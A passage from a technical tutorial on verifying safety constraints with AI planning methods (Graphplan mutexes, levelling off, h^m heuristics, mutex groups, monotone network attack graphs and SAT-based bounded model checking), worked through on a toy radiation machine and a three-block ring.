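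For the faulty machine, *open* and *on* are mutex at layer 2, which proves that no sequence of two actions or fewer leads to the forbidden state. At layer 3 they are no longer mutex, and the check raises an alarm. Listing the states gave the same answers, so this alarm is correct.

Boutilier and colleagues describe the graph as overestimating the set of reachable states, which suits a planner because the search space still contains every legitimate plan. The graph is therefore an over-approximation, so a verifier that checks it will not miss a violation.

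Nearly all the precision in this example comes from the mutexes. Without them, the graph would have *open* and *on* together in layer 2 for both versions of the machine, so it could prove safety for only one step and would raise an alarm about the interlocked version. Blum and Furst also ranked mutexes first among the reasons for Graphplan's speed, ahead of its use of parallel actions and its record of failed subgoals.

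### The interlocked machine and levelling off

In the interlocked version, open-door also needs *off*. Fact layers 0, 1 and 2 come out exactly as before, because the beam cannot be on before the second step and the extra precondition has nothing to prevent until then. The two versions first differ in action layer 3, where *open* and *on* each have two possible sources:

| Source of *open* | Source of *on* | Faulty version | Interlocked version |
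|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | beam-start | mutex: open-door deletes *shut* | mutex: open-door deletes *shut* |
| open-door | no-op for *on* | compatible | mutex: needs *off* and *on* |
| no-op for *open* | beam-start | mutex: needs *open* and *shut* | mutex: needs *open* and *shut* |
| no-op for *open* | no-op for *on* | mutex: needs *open* and *on* | mutex: needs *open* and *on* |

The interlock rules out the one combination that was previously allowed. The pairs *open*/*on*, *shut*/*open* and *off*/*on* all stay mutex at layer 3, which is identical to layer 2.

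Each new layer depends only on the preceding fact layer and its mutexes, so identical layers produce identical successors, and layer 4 and all later layers will be the same. Blum and Furst describe such a graph as having levelled off. Since *open* and *on* are mutex in the layer that repeats, no sequence of actions of any length can make both true at once. Three rounds of the loop have therefore proved the interlocked machine safe at every horizon, without using the list of five reachable states.

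A planning graph has levelled off only when both its facts and its mutexes repeat. In the faulty machine, layers 2 and 3 contain the same five facts, and *open* and *on* are still mutex at layer 2. A program that compared only the facts would therefore stop at layer 2 and report that the machine is safe for ever, although one more step can open the door while the beam is running. Bryce and Kambhampati first define levelling off by the facts alone, which is correct for the graph they are describing because it has no mutexes. Anyone who adds mutexes to a program based on that definition also has to change its stopping rule.

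Every graph levels off eventually, and fairly soon. Each new layer that differs from the last must add a fact or make a pair of facts compatible, and neither change can be undone. With *n* facts there can be at most *n* additions and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 newly compatible pairs, so the graph has at most

*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

changes in it. For the radiation machine the limit is 15, and the two versions stop changing at layers 3 and 2. Because changes go in one direction only, a program can detect a repeat by comparing the number of facts and the number of mutexes in successive layers, without comparing the layers themselves.

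No rule in the construction mentions doors, yet the graph rules out a door being open and shut at once. Blum and Furst explain why with the example of an object that can move between places. If the object starts in one place, the mutex rules carry that restriction forward from layer to layer. If the initial state wrongly lists it in two places, it can remain in two places. Similarly, if the initial state of an interlocked machine listed *shut* and *open* together, they would be compatible at every layer, and the check would raise an alarm at layer 2, which is correct for that initial state. A verdict therefore applies to one initial state, and changing that state means building a new graph.

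### Size and cost

The faulty machine's graph is larger than its list of six states, so the graph isn't useful for a machine this small. It becomes useful when a problem has many more facts. Bryce and Kambhampati describe a version of their rover problem with two rovers, 20 locations and 15 types of data. It has 420 facts and 2⁴²⁰ possible states, about 2.7 × 10¹²⁶. A fact layer for this problem has at most 420 facts and 87,990 pairs of facts, and the graph must level off within 88,410 changes.

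Blum and Furst prove in general that the size of the graph, and the time to build it, are polynomial in the size of the task and the number of layers. Their theorem is about action templates with parameters, such as "load cargo *x* into rocket *y* at place *z*". Suppose there are *n* objects and *m* templates, each with at most *r* parameters. Every parameter can stand for any of the *n* objects, which gives at most *m* × *nʳ* actions. If each action adds at most *ℓ* facts and *p* facts are true at the start, a fact layer contains at most

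*p* + *ℓ* × *m* × *nʳ*

facts. An action layer has the actions and one no-op for each fact. Recording mutexes means comparing pairs, which at most squares these numbers.

The graph stays small under two assumptions. Actions cannot create objects, so the set of possible facts is fixed. The theorem also treats *r* as a constant, because *nʳ* grows quickly with *r*. For example, a template with six parameters has a million copies when there are ten objects. The graph is small because a layer records single facts and pairs of facts, while a list of states records every combination. *Building a Planning Graph* (LaValle, 2020) makes the same comparison with exact search, which may produce a graph of exponential size.

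In one of Blum and Furst's experiments, two rockets had to deliver cargo to two destinations. The planning graph had 150 nodes for two deliveries and grew by 37 nodes with each additional delivery. Finding the mutexes took most of the time needed to build the graph.

The number of mutexes can still be a burden. Long and Fox (2011), in *Efficient Implementation of the Plan Graph in STAN*, reduce the work by separating permanent mutexes from temporary ones. Interference between two actions depends only on their definitions, so their planner tests for it once. It retests competing needs only when the preconditions have lost a mutex since the previous layer. The tests themselves are operations on strings of bits, one bit for each fact. Two actions *a* and *b* interfere if

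((needs(*a*) ∨ adds(*a*)) ∧ deletes(*b*)) ∨ ((needs(*b*) ∨ adds(*b*)) ∧ deletes(*a*))

contains a 1 anywhere. With the bits in the order *shut*, *open*, *off*, *on*, *armed*, beam-start needs or adds 10011 and open-door deletes 10000. Their overlap is 10000, so the actions interfere. STAN also stops building layers once the graph has levelled off. For a verifier this means that a horizon of a million costs no more than the horizon at which the layers begin to repeat.

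Gerevini, Saetti and Serina (2011), in *Planning through Stochastic Local Search and Temporal Action Graphs in LPG*, avoid building the full graph, which they found very computationally demanding for large problems. They use a separate algorithm to compute only persistent mutexes, those that remain after the graph has levelled off. On the problems they tested, it found all the persistent mutexes that the usual construction found, in less time. A verifier can prove the interlocked machine safe using only persistent mutexes. They don't help with the faulty machine, because the proof that it is safe for the first two steps depends on a temporary mutex between *open* and *on*.

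### Negations, alternatives and longer conditions

So far the unsafe condition has been a pair of facts. Suppose the beam must also never run unless the machine is armed. The unsafe condition for this second rule is "*on* and not *armed*", but the layers have no entry for "not *armed*". Finding *armed* in a layer does not rule out "not *armed*", because it means only that *armed* might be true.

The usual remedy is to give the negation a fact of its own. Let *unarmed* be true at the start, and let arm delete it. In general, the new fact is true initially if the old one is false, every action that adds the old fact deletes the new one, and every action that deletes the old fact adds the new one. The rules then derive the rest:

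- At layer 1, *armed* comes only from arm and *unarmed* only from its no-op. Arm deletes *unarmed*, so the facts are mutex.
- At layer 2, *on* comes only from beam-start, which needs *armed*. The no-op for *unarmed* needs *unarmed*. These are competing needs, so *on* and *unarmed* are mutex.
- At layer 3, *on* can also come from its no-op, but that no-op has competing needs with the one for *unarmed*, because *on* and *unarmed* were mutex at layer 2.

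The mutex is still present when both versions of the graph level off, so even the faulty machine always obeys this second rule. Nau's *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* include negated facts directly in the layers and add a rule that a fact and its negation are always mutex. Both methods at most double the number of facts.

An unsafe condition may also list alternatives. A state is unsafe under "*open* and *on*, or *on* and *unarmed*" if either part is true, so the verifier has to rule out each part separately. It can certify the whole condition only up to the shortest horizon it can certify for any part. For the faulty machine, that is two steps, because of the door. The graph doesn't depend on the unsafe condition, so the same graph can be used for every part and for every other safety constraint on the same model and initial state. The number of parts can be a problem, though, because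 a condition of the form "(*a*₁ or *b*₁) and (*a*₂ or *b*₂) and …" with 20 brackets expands into 2²⁰ parts, more than a million.

A condition that requires three or more facts is excluded at a layer if any of them is missing or any two are mutex. Bryce and Kambhampati state that any set of facts containing a mutex pair is unreachable at that layer. With the warning light added to the machine, "the door is open, the beam is on and the light is off" contains *open* and *on*, so the proof for the interlocked machine already covers it. If all the facts are present and no two are mutex, the check raises an alarm, even though the facts may be impossible to combine.

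Rules about the order of events are even simpler to test, because a monitor turns each rule into the single fact *violated*, and the verifier only has to look for that fact in the layers. For the warning-light rule on the machine without any safeguard, *violated* first appears in layer 2, which agrees with the exact answer.

Now suppose that a relay blocks the start button until the light has been on. Lamp-on adds the fact *latched*, nothing deletes it, and beam-start needs it. The copy of beam-start that would add *violated* also needs the monitor to be in its *waiting* state. But turning on the lamp takes the monitor out of *waiting*, so *latched* and *waiting* are mutex at every layer that has both. Checking that an action's own preconditions are compatible is therefore enough to keep this copy out of every action layer, so *violated* never appears. Once the graph levels off, the rule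 is proved for all plan lengths.

### Why an alarm may be false

The safety test works in only one direction. Two facts can be compatible at layer *t* even if no sequence of *t* actions can make both true.

In the radiation machine example, *open* and *armed* are compatible at layer 1 because open-door and arm do not interfere. But opening the door and arming the machine takes two actions, so if a rule forbade this combination, the check would raise an alarm one step early. This happens because one step of a planning graph can include several independent actions, whereas the horizon *k* counts single actions.

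Bryce and Kambhampati describe a variant, the serial planning graph, in which any two actions in a layer are mutex unless one is a no-op. Here *open* and *armed* are mutex at layer 1 and become compatible at layer 2, which is correct when actions are executed one at a time. The serial graph has more mutexes and levels off much later, and Bryce and Kambhampati report that planners seldom use it.

Parallel steps also help a verifier, because a proof of safety at layer *t* covers every plan that fits into *t* parallel steps, however many actions it has. In the rocket problem, a plan can load everything in one step, move the rockets in the next and unload everything in the third. With ten pieces of cargo and two rockets, this plan has 22 actions in three steps. Independent actions lead to the same state in any order, and a state partway through a step is also the result of a step with fewer actions.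 A proof at layer 3 therefore covers every state the 22 actions pass through, whatever their order within each step.

Checking preconditions only in pairs can also cause false alarms that don't involve counting. Kambhampati notes that even a single fact can appear in a layer without being achievable by that point, because the construction never checks all the preconditions together. Better rules could find more mutexes, but no fast procedure is likely to find them all. To show why, Blum and Furst add two new facts to an arbitrary planning problem, one that requires half of the goals and one that requires the other half. Deciding whether the two facts are mutex is then equivalent to deciding whether the whole problem has a solution, which is PSPACE-complete.

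### A proof without search from 1997

Blum and Furst tested Graphplan on three "monkey and bananas" puzzles that came with another planner, UCPOP. One of the three has no solution. Graphplan extended its graph for that puzzle to seven time steps and 700 nodes, by which point the graph had levelled off with some of the goals still mutex. After 2.8 seconds on a DECstation 2100 workstation, Graphplan reported that no plan exists, without doing any search. The two solvable puzzles took 0.7 and 3.4 seconds, with graphs of 304 and 824 nodes. On all three, Graphplan spent most of its time building the graph.

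If an unsafe condition replaced the goals, the result for the unsolvable puzzle would prove safety for plans of every length. The timing is only of historical interest, and one puzzle can't show how often real safety constraints reduce to a persistent mutex. Blum and Furst describe an unsolvable problem in which every pair of goals is compatible, so the graph levels off without showing that the problem is unsolvable. In such cases Graphplan has to search, and it needs a more elaborate test to determine when it can stop.

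## False alarms and how to reduce them

Blum and Furst give an example of an unsolvable problem that their quick test misses. There are three blocks, A, B and C, and the goals are A on B, B on C and C on A. A tower achieves any two of these goals, but all three together would make a ring.

The check raises a false alarm if the unsafe condition is the ring, in which A is on B, B is on C and C is on A. Suppose all three blocks start on the table, and each action moves one block to the table or onto another block. Nothing may be on top of the block that moves or the block that receives it. At layer 1 of the planning graph, each pair of the ring's three facts is mutex. For example, moving A onto B covers B, but B must be clear to move onto C. By layer 2, B can move first and A second, so this mutex disappears, and the other two disappear in the same way. Mutexes that disappear never return, so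 the check raises an alarm at layer 2 and every later layer.

The graph loses precision here because it splits the condition into pairs. Each pair is possible, but in a different tower, and the graph doesn't record that the three towers can't exist at once. An analysis that tracks only single facts raises more false alarms, and one that tracks triples raises fewer but takes more computation.

### Ignoring deletes

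The coarsest analysis in common use is the delete relaxation, which drops the delete list of every action so that facts only accumulate. In the relaxed version of the interlocked radiation machine, *off* stays true after the beam starts, so the door can open while the beam is on. Any two facts that are reachable separately are also reachable together under the relaxation, because one action sequence can follow the other without undoing what it achieved. The relaxation can therefore prove that two facts never hold together only up to some horizon, unless one of them is unreachable on its own.

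The length of that horizon depends on how the analyst counts steps. In the radiation machine, *open* and *armed* each take one action and *on* takes two. The cautious method uses the largest step count among the facts in the unsafe condition, which is 2 for *open* and *on*. The true number of steps is never smaller than this count, so the check certifies that the machine is safe for one step, as a planning graph without mutexes does.

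Some counts that work well in a planner are unsafe in a verifier. The planner HSP adds the costs of the facts, but Haslum and Geffner point out in *Admissible Heuristics for Optimal Planning* (2000) that the sum may be too high. The sum for *armed* and *on* is 3, although the actions arm and beam-start achieve both in two steps. A verifier that used the sum would wrongly certify that the two facts cannot occur together within two steps.

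The length of the shortest plan for the relaxed machine is a better lower bound. For *open* and *on*, that plan is arm, beam-start, open-door, which has the correct length for the faulty version. But finding a shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, as *The FF Planning System* (2011) notes. FF instead uses a relaxed plan that Graphplan finds in polynomial time. That plan may be longer than the shortest one, so its length is not a safe lower bound either.

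### Tracking larger sets of facts

Haslum and Geffner defined a family of estimates, *h*ᵐ, in which *m* is the number of facts tracked together. Each estimate is a lower bound on the number of actions needed to make a set of facts *S* true. The calculation works backwards: it considers each possible last action and works out what had to be true before it. With every action costing 1, the recursion, in the form that Haslum (2011), in *Improving Heuristics Through Relaxed Search*, gives it, has three cases:

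- If every fact in *S* is true initially, *h*ᵐ(*S*) = 0.
- Otherwise, if *S* has at most *m* facts, *h*ᵐ(*S*) = 1 + min *h*ᵐ((*S* ∖ add(*a*)) ∪ needs(*a*)), where the minimum is over all actions *a* that add a fact in *S* and delete none.
- If *S* has more than *m* facts, *h*ᵐ(*S*) is the largest value of *h*ᵐ(*T*) among the subsets *T* of *S* with at most *m* facts.

The approximation comes from the third case, which treats a large set as no harder to achieve than its hardest small part. If no action qualifies in the second case, the value is infinite. To solve the equations, a program gives each small set the value 0 if it is true initially and infinity otherwise, then lowers the values using the second case until they stop changing. The model is safe up to *k* steps if *h*ᵐ of the unsafe condition is greater than *k*, and safe at every horizon if it is infinite.

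For *m* = 1, the recursion ignores deletes and gives the highest cost of any single fact. For *m* = 2, Haslum and Geffner's version for parallel steps gives the same values as Graphplan's mutexes without building layers. Their sequential version counts single actions, so it gives the correct value of 2 for *open* and *armed*, as the serial planning graph does.

The faulty machine shows how *m* = 2 works. The action that makes *open* and *on* both true must be beam-start or open-door. If it is beam-start, the door must already be both open and shut. That pair has an infinite value, because every action that adds one fact deletes the other. If it is open-door, *on* and *shut* must hold beforehand, which takes two actions, so the value is 3, which is exact. In the interlocked version, open-door also needs *off*. The pair *off* and *on* has an infinite value, so *open* and *on* does too.

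For the ring of blocks, *m* = 2 gives the cost of the most expensive pair, which is 2. With *m* = 3, the second case applies to the whole ring. Suppose the last action moves A onto B. A must then be clear, but C is already on A. The other two possible last moves run into the same contradiction with different blocks. It remains to check that the recursion gives "C on A" and "A clear" an infinite cost. Consider three pairs:

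- C on A, and A clear
- B on A, and A clear
- C on A, and B on A

None of these pairs is true initially. Any action that completes one of the pairs without deleting part of it requires another of the pairs to be true beforehand. For example, clearing A while C stays on it requires B to have been on A as well. If any of the three pairs had a finite cost, the one with the lowest cost would require another with an even lower cost, which is impossible, so all three costs are infinite. The ring therefore has infinite cost too, which removes the false alarm.

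| Facts tracked together | Interlocked machine | Ring of three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | false alarm from *k* = 2 | false alarm from *k* = 1 |
| 2 | safe at every *k* | false alarm from *k* = 2 |
| 3 | safe at every *k* | safe at every *k* |

No fixed *m* is enough to rule out every ring. In a ring of *m* + 1 blocks, any *m* of the facts describe a possible tower, so *h*ᵐ raises a false alarm.

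With *n* facts, the number of sets of *m* facts to track grows roughly as *n*ᵐ. The rover problem with 420 facts has 87,990 pairs, about 12.3 million triples and about 1.28 billion sets of four. Haslum puts the practical limit for a complete table at *m* = 2 and observes that, on most planning problems, each increase beyond that brings a smaller gain.

His alternative computes only part of the table for *m* = 3 and above, by searching backwards from the goal, and combines it with the complete table for pairs. This should suit a verifier, which needs values only for the unsafe condition and the sets that lead to it. For a ring of 20 blocks, a complete table for *m* = 20 is infeasible, but a backward search needs only one step from the ring, because each possible last move requires a pair that the table for *m* = 2 already excludes.

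Haslum tested the idea on the domains of the 2004 planning competition with two planners that differed only in whether they used it. The partial tables saved more time than they took to compute in only some domains, and mainly on hard problems. These were domains where small sets of goals took less time to expand than large ones and tended to lead to other small sets. Haslum measured planning time, so the results don't give a rate of false alarms for safety constraints.

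Haslum showed in *h^m(P) = h^1(P^m)* that an analyst can also compute *h*ᵐ by changing the planning task. In the new task, each fact stands for a set of *m* original facts, and the simple analysis for *m* = 1 gives the same values. *Lifted Sequential Planning with Lazy Constraint Generation Solvers* (2023) extends the recursion to formulas with variables, which would let one test cover a condition such as "some door is open while some beam is on".

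### Mutex groups

A mutex group is a set of facts of which at most one is true in any reachable state. In the radiation machine, *shut* and *open* form a mutex group. *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad* (Filipe and Behnke, 2026) gives the example of a package that is either at one location or in one vehicle. It uses variables in such groups, so a single pattern covers every package.

A mutex group of 20 facts replaces 190 mutex pairs but holds no more information than they do, because "at most one of these" means exactly that no two are true together. Mutex groups therefore can't remove the false alarm about the ring, in which every pair of facts is possible. They are useful because a program can often find them quickly without building any layers, and because they hold at every horizon.

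Most algorithms for finding invariants propose a condition, then check that it is true initially and that no single action can break it. If the check fails, the algorithm weakens the condition and tries again (Helmert and Röger, 2024, *Planning and Optimization E2. Invariants and Mutexes*). A condition that passes holds in every reachable state, so if it contradicts the unsafe condition, the model is safe. The same kind of reasoning can extend a bounded result to plans of any length.

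Fišer and Komenda proved in *Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups for Classical Planning* that finding mutex groups in general is PSPACE-complete, so they proposed a narrower kind, the fact-alternating group. Such a group has at most one true fact initially, and no action adds more facts from the group than it both needs and deletes. Every new fact therefore replaces an old one. For example, open-door adds *open* and both needs and deletes *shut*, and shut-door does the reverse, so *shut* and *open* form a fact-alternating group.

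*Off* and *on* fail this test, although they can never be true together. Beam-start deletes *off* but does not list it as a precondition, so the test does not count *on* as replacing *off*. Adding the precondition fixes this and makes no new state reachable.

The pair *open* and *on* in the interlocked machine is a harder case. A group with both facts would also need *shut*, to balance open-door, and *off*, to balance beam-start. But *shut* and *off* are both true initially, which breaks the limit of one. The test therefore finds that the door has one position and, after the repair, that the beam has one setting, but it misses the interlock. A verifier that relied on these two groups alone would still raise a false alarm, but tracking pairs with *h*² removes it.

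Finding fact-alternating groups is still NP-complete. Fišer and Komenda's extended abstract (2018) presents a method that finds all the maximal ones with integer linear programming. The number of tasks solved in domains from the 2011 and 2014 planning competitions rose substantially when the groups were used to discard actions that can never apply.

Later work finds the groups in the original PDDL file, before a program writes out every combination of objects. *Lifted Fact-Alternating Mutex Groups and Pruned Grounding of Classical Planning Problems* proves that the translator in Fast Downward, a widely used planning system, finds only some of the fact-alternating groups, and gives an algorithm that finds more. Filipe and Behnke use such groups to represent states compactly in a planner. Their encodings with groups beat the previous best system in five of nine benchmark domains, but their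 encoding without groups was not competitive. They note that the available procedures usually find only some of the groups.

*FONDANT* (2026), a planner for actions with uncertain outcomes, combines the groups from Fast Downward's translation with the pairs that *h*² excludes. Even among pairs, *h*² misses some that are unreachable. If an action requires the whole ring of blocks and adds a fact *jammed*, the analysis treats the action as applicable and *jammed* as reachable, so one false alarm can lead to others.

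All permanent mutexes can be computed without comparing every pair of actions. *Mutex Graphs and Multicliques* (2019) uses the serial planning graph's rule that any two actions other than no-ops are mutex, which gives the same permanent mutexes as the usual graph.

### When ignoring deletes is exact

The delete relaxation has no effect when actions delete no facts. No action can then disable another, so an agent can carry out every applicable action at each step, one after another, and reach a state that contains every fact in the next layer. All the facts in a layer can therefore be true together, and an alarm always corresponds to a real violation.

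This argument holds only when preconditions and unsafe conditions require facts to be true, never false, and when length is measured in parallel steps. Deciding whether *k* single actions are enough remains hard, because it amounts to finding a shortest relaxed plan.

Such models are used in network security. An attack graph shows how an intruder could combine weaknesses in a network, for example by breaking into one machine and using it to reach the next. Early versions often listed whole states and grew exponentially. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoided this growth by assuming that an attacker never loses anything already gained, which they call monotonicity.

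Their facts are attributes such as "the attacker has root access to host 2" or "host 1 can connect to host 2", and their actions are exploits. For instance, one exploit uses the program rcp to copy files to a victim. It needs rcp and a shell on the attacking machine, a network connection, and a victim that trusts that machine. The algorithm builds layers of attributes as a planning graph does, but without mutexes. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of exploits times the square of the number of attributes.

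In the worked example, an attacker outside a firewall wants root access to the second of two hosts behind it. The model has 60 attributes and 30 exploits, and the goal first appears in layer 3. Only 8 of the exploits appear in any minimal attack, meaning an attack with no superfluous exploits. Some attacks would trigger the network's intrusion detection system. The layers can't directly test for "root access without an alert" because it contains a negation, but an analyst could rebuild them without the exploits that cause alerts.

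Ammann and colleagues cite an earlier study of five hosts and eight exploits, in which the model checker NuSMV ran for two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Each state took 229 bits to describe, so a monotone graph would need at most 229 nodes. That graph would be much smaller, but its nodes are attributes rather than states, and Ammann and colleagues give no running time for their method on the five-host network.

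### Attackers who lose something

Real exploits can cost an attacker something. Ammann and colleagues discuss three that do:

- Forwarding traffic through an intermediate host uses up a port there.
- The "code green" exploit patches the weakness that it used.
- An attack on the remote login service sshd stops the service.

They argue that a monotone model is still reasonable in each case because, for example, an attacker can switch one port back and forth between two uses or restart sshd after gaining root access. Their laboratory had encoded exploits from penetration-testing courses for more than a year and found none for which the assumption was less plausible than in the first two examples, though they add that this is no guarantee.

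If an attacker does lose something, contrary to the assumption, the model can only contain too many attacks. A network that passes the check is still safe, and the error can only lead to a false alarm and perhaps an unnecessary repair. The sshd exploit also has a precondition that the attacker does not yet have root access. The model allows no negation, so Ammann and colleagues drop this precondition, which is safe for the same reason. Leaving out the whole exploit instead could hide a real attack.

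The check can also miss an attack if someone else changes the network. For example, an administrator might open a port during the attack, adding a fact that no exploit in the model could add. *On the Soundness of Infrastructure Adversaries* (2021) lets the attacker start from any state that the defender's actions can produce. This covers changes before the attack but not during it. *CloudLens* (2024), which looks for attacks on cloud systems, keeps the deletes and adapts the planning graph.

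Monotone models are less suitable for estimating an attacker's chance of success. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an exploit against a web server succeeds with probability 0.5, has no effect with probability 0.49 and crashes the server with probability 0.01, which ends the attack on that server. With up to three independent attempts, the attacker succeeds with probability 86.5%, while a monotone model, which ignores the crash, gives 87.5%. If half of the unsuccessful attempts crashed the server, the true probability would fall to 65.6%, but the monotone model would still give 87.5%.

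## Searching exactly for a violation within the horizon

To find out whether an alarm from a planning graph is real, a verifier has to search for a sequence of actions that leads to an unsafe state. Graphplan searches the graph backwards from the alarm. The alternative is to write all trajectories of up to *k* steps as a single logical formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. With both methods, a search that finishes produces a counterexample or a proof that none exists within the horizon.

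### Searching the graph backwards

The search takes the unsafe condition as a set of goals at fact layer *t* and moves back one layer at a time. As Blum and Furst describe it, the procedure is:

1. Go through the goals in any order. For each goal that no chosen action adds yet, choose an action from action layer *t* that adds it and is not mutex with the actions chosen so far. No-ops count as actions.
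2. If a goal has no such action left, go back and change an earlier choice.
3. When every goal has an action, collect the preconditions of the chosen actions. They become the goals at layer *t* − 1.
4. Stop with a plan on reaching layer 0, where every fact is true.
5. If all choices for a set of goals fail, record the set and its layer as unsolvable. Look up each new set in this record before searching it.

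For the faulty radiation machine, the alarm first occurs at layer 3:

| Layer | Goals | Chosen actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | open, on | open-door, no-op for *on* |
| 2 | shut, on | no-op for *shut*, beam-start |
| 1 | shut, armed | no-op for *shut*, arm |
| 0 | shut, off | none, because both are true initially |

Reading the table from the bottom up and skipping the no-ops gives the sequence arm, beam-start, open-door. The search had few alternatives. At layer 2, *shut* could also come from shut-door, but shut-door can't be chosen alongside beam-start because it needs an open door and beam-start needs a shut one.

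The ring of three blocks, which raises a false alarm at layer 2, requires more search. No block can complete the ring by moving, because it would have to be clear while another block sits on it, and moving both in the same step would interfere. The only other option is three no-ops, which need the whole ring at layer 1, where its facts are still mutex. The search fails, and Graphplan records the ring as unsolvable at layer 2. At layer 3, the moves fail for the same reason. The three no-ops are now compatible, but they need the ring at layer 2, which Graphplan has already recorded as unsolvable. Each further layer adds hardly any search.

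Blum and Furst's search continues only from minimal sets of actions, in which every action supplies a goal that the others do not. They prove that if a set of goals is unsolvable, the search examines the same sets one layer down regardless of the order of the goals. The order still matters in a planner's final search because it can affect how soon that search succeeds. When a verifier proves safety, no search succeeds, so the order affects only the time spent on each set.

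On a puzzle about changing a flat tyre, whose shortest plan takes 12 steps and 19 actions, Graphplan formed between 105 and 246 sets of subgoals, depending on the order of the goals, and took at most 1.3 seconds. Blum and Furst call the mutexes critical to this result. The search does worse when mutexes disappear early. For example, if an agent has to visit every place on a map where all places are connected, any two visits are compatible after two steps, and Graphplan can be quite slow.

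For such maps, counting goals gives a lower bound on plan length. If *n* of the goal facts are initially false and no two of them can become true in the same step, any plan needs at least *n* steps. An unsafe condition that requires ten such visits is therefore impossible at *k* = 9, even if pairwise checks don't rule it out. Finding the largest group of such facts is a hard problem, so Blum and Furst build a group greedily. A smaller group gives a weaker bound that is still correct.

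They also point out that a planner could reuse the graph and the record of unsolvable sets for another problem with the same actions and initial state, although Graphplan did not implement this. A verifier checking twenty safety constraints on one machine has twenty such problems to solve.

### One formula for all trajectories

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed translating planning problems into propositional logic, an approach called planning as satisfiability. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. If there are none, the formula is unsatisfiable. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) applied the same idea to hardware and called it bounded model checking. Until then, model checkers mostly stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which can outgrow the computer's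 memory.

The formula for a horizon *k* is

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (*u*(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ *u*(*s*ₖ))

where *I* is true only of the initial state, *T* is true of two states if one step leads from the first to the second, and *u* is the unsafe condition. Values that satisfy the formula describe a trajectory with an unsafe state on it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such trajectory exists within *k* steps.

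Each fact needs one variable per time point, and each action one variable per step. At *k* = 3, the radiation machine has four time points and three steps, which makes 20 fact variables and 15 action variables. Here *on*₂ means that the beam is on after two steps, and beam-start₂ that beam-start is the second step. Rintanen (2021), in *Planning and SAT*, gives the clauses for preconditions, effects and unchanged facts in a general form that also allows conditional effects. For this machine, the formula consists of:

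| Clause type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | every fact has its initial value | *shut*₀, *off*₀, ¬*open*₀, ¬*on*₀, ¬*armed*₀ |
| Precondition | an action needs its preconditions just before its step | beam-startₜ → *shut*ₜ₋₁ ∧ *armed*ₜ₋₁ |
| Effect | its effects hold just after | beam-startₜ → *on*ₜ ∧ ¬*off*ₜ |
| Frame | a fact changes only if an action changes it | ¬*open*ₜ₋₁ ∧ *open*ₜ → open-doorₜ |
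| Exclusion | no two actions share a step | ¬open-doorₜ ∨ ¬beam-startₜ |
| Unsafe condition | the last state is unsafe | *open*ₖ ∧ *on*ₖ |

The last row tests only the final state, whereas the general formula tests every state. Testing the final state is enough here because a step may contain no action, so a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state early can stay there until step *k*. This doesn't work in Kautz and Selman's 1992 encoding, which requires exactly one action at each step. For example, if a machine's only actions are opening and shutting a door that starts shut, the door is open after one action and shut after two, so testing only the final state at *k* = 2 would miss the open door.

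At *k* = 2, a few deductions settle the formula for the faulty machine:

1. *On*₁ is false, because only beam-start₁ could make it true and the machine is not armed at the start.
2. *On*₂ must be true, so the frame clause requires beam-start₂, which in turn requires *shut*₁.
3. Beam-start₂ excludes open-door₂. *Open*₂ must be true, so the door was already open and *open*₁ is true.
4. The door was not open at the start, so open-door₁ is true. Its effect makes *shut*₁ false, which contradicts the second deduction.

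The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and no two actions can produce the forbidden state. At *k* = 3, the 35 variables have about 34 billion combinations of values, and exactly one satisfies the formula. In that combination, the true action variables are arm₁, beam-start₂ and open-door₃. In the interlocked version, open-door₃ also needs *off*₂, which beam-start₂ makes false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. This proof covers only three steps, and a larger horizon needs another query or a different kind of argument.

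Mistakes in the encoding can cause false alarms or hide real violations. Omitting the frame clauses causes false alarms because the door could open by itself, and so does omitting the negative facts in the initial state, because the solver could start with the beam on. A wrong extra clause is more dangerous because it can remove real trajectories. If an engineer added a clause that *shut* and *off* can never both be true, it would contradict the initial state, so the formula would be unsatisfiable at every horizon and the machine would appear safe. A simple precaution is to remove the unsafe condition and confirm that the solver can satisfy the rest.

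### Reusing the planning graph

After a planning graph raises an alarm, its mutexes can still help a SAT solver if they are added to the formula as clauses. For the interlocked machine, the clause ¬*open*ₜ ∨ ¬*on*ₜ holds at every time point and makes the formula unsatisfiable at once. Rintanen describes the speed-up from such clauses as potentially tremendous, because the solver no longer has to consider states it would later find unreachable.

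In *Pushing the Envelope*, Kautz and Selman (1996) translated whole planning graphs into clauses. Each fact implies that some action in the preceding layer adds it, each action implies its preconditions, and conflicting actions exclude each other. The graph's remaining mutual exclusions follow from these clauses, so adding them affects the speed but not the answer. *Unifying SAT-based and Graph-based Planning* describes their later planner, Blackbox, which combines the graph with SAT solving and outperformed both of the methods it combines on some hard benchmark problems.

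This translation can produce false violations if the unsafe condition contains a negation. It doesn't force a fact to be true after an action adds it, so the solver can satisfy "*on* and not *armed*" by leaving *armed* false even after an action adds it. Representing the negation as a separate fact, such as *unarmed*, fixes this, as it does for the graph's own layers.

### Rules that something must eventually happen

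No finite trajectory can break a rule such as "a beam that is on must eventually go off", because the beam might go off one step later. Biere and colleagues handle such rules by looking for trajectories that return to an earlier state and can therefore repeat for ever. Their formula also requires a transition from *s*ₖ back to some *s*ₗ with *l* ≤ *k*.

They illustrate this with a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts, but an error feeds in a 1 at each shift instead of a 0. At *k* = 2, the solver finds a trajectory that loops back to its first state and in which all three bits are 1 in every state. On the faulty radiation machine, the sequence arm, beam-start, open-door leads to a state from which shut-door returns to the state before the door opened. The door can open and shut forever while the beam stays on, so the rule fails at *k* = 3. If the encoding allows empty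 steps, the rule already fails at *k* = 2, because the machine can stay in one state with the beam on. Whether that counts as a violation depends on whether anything obliges the operator to act.

### Several actions in one step

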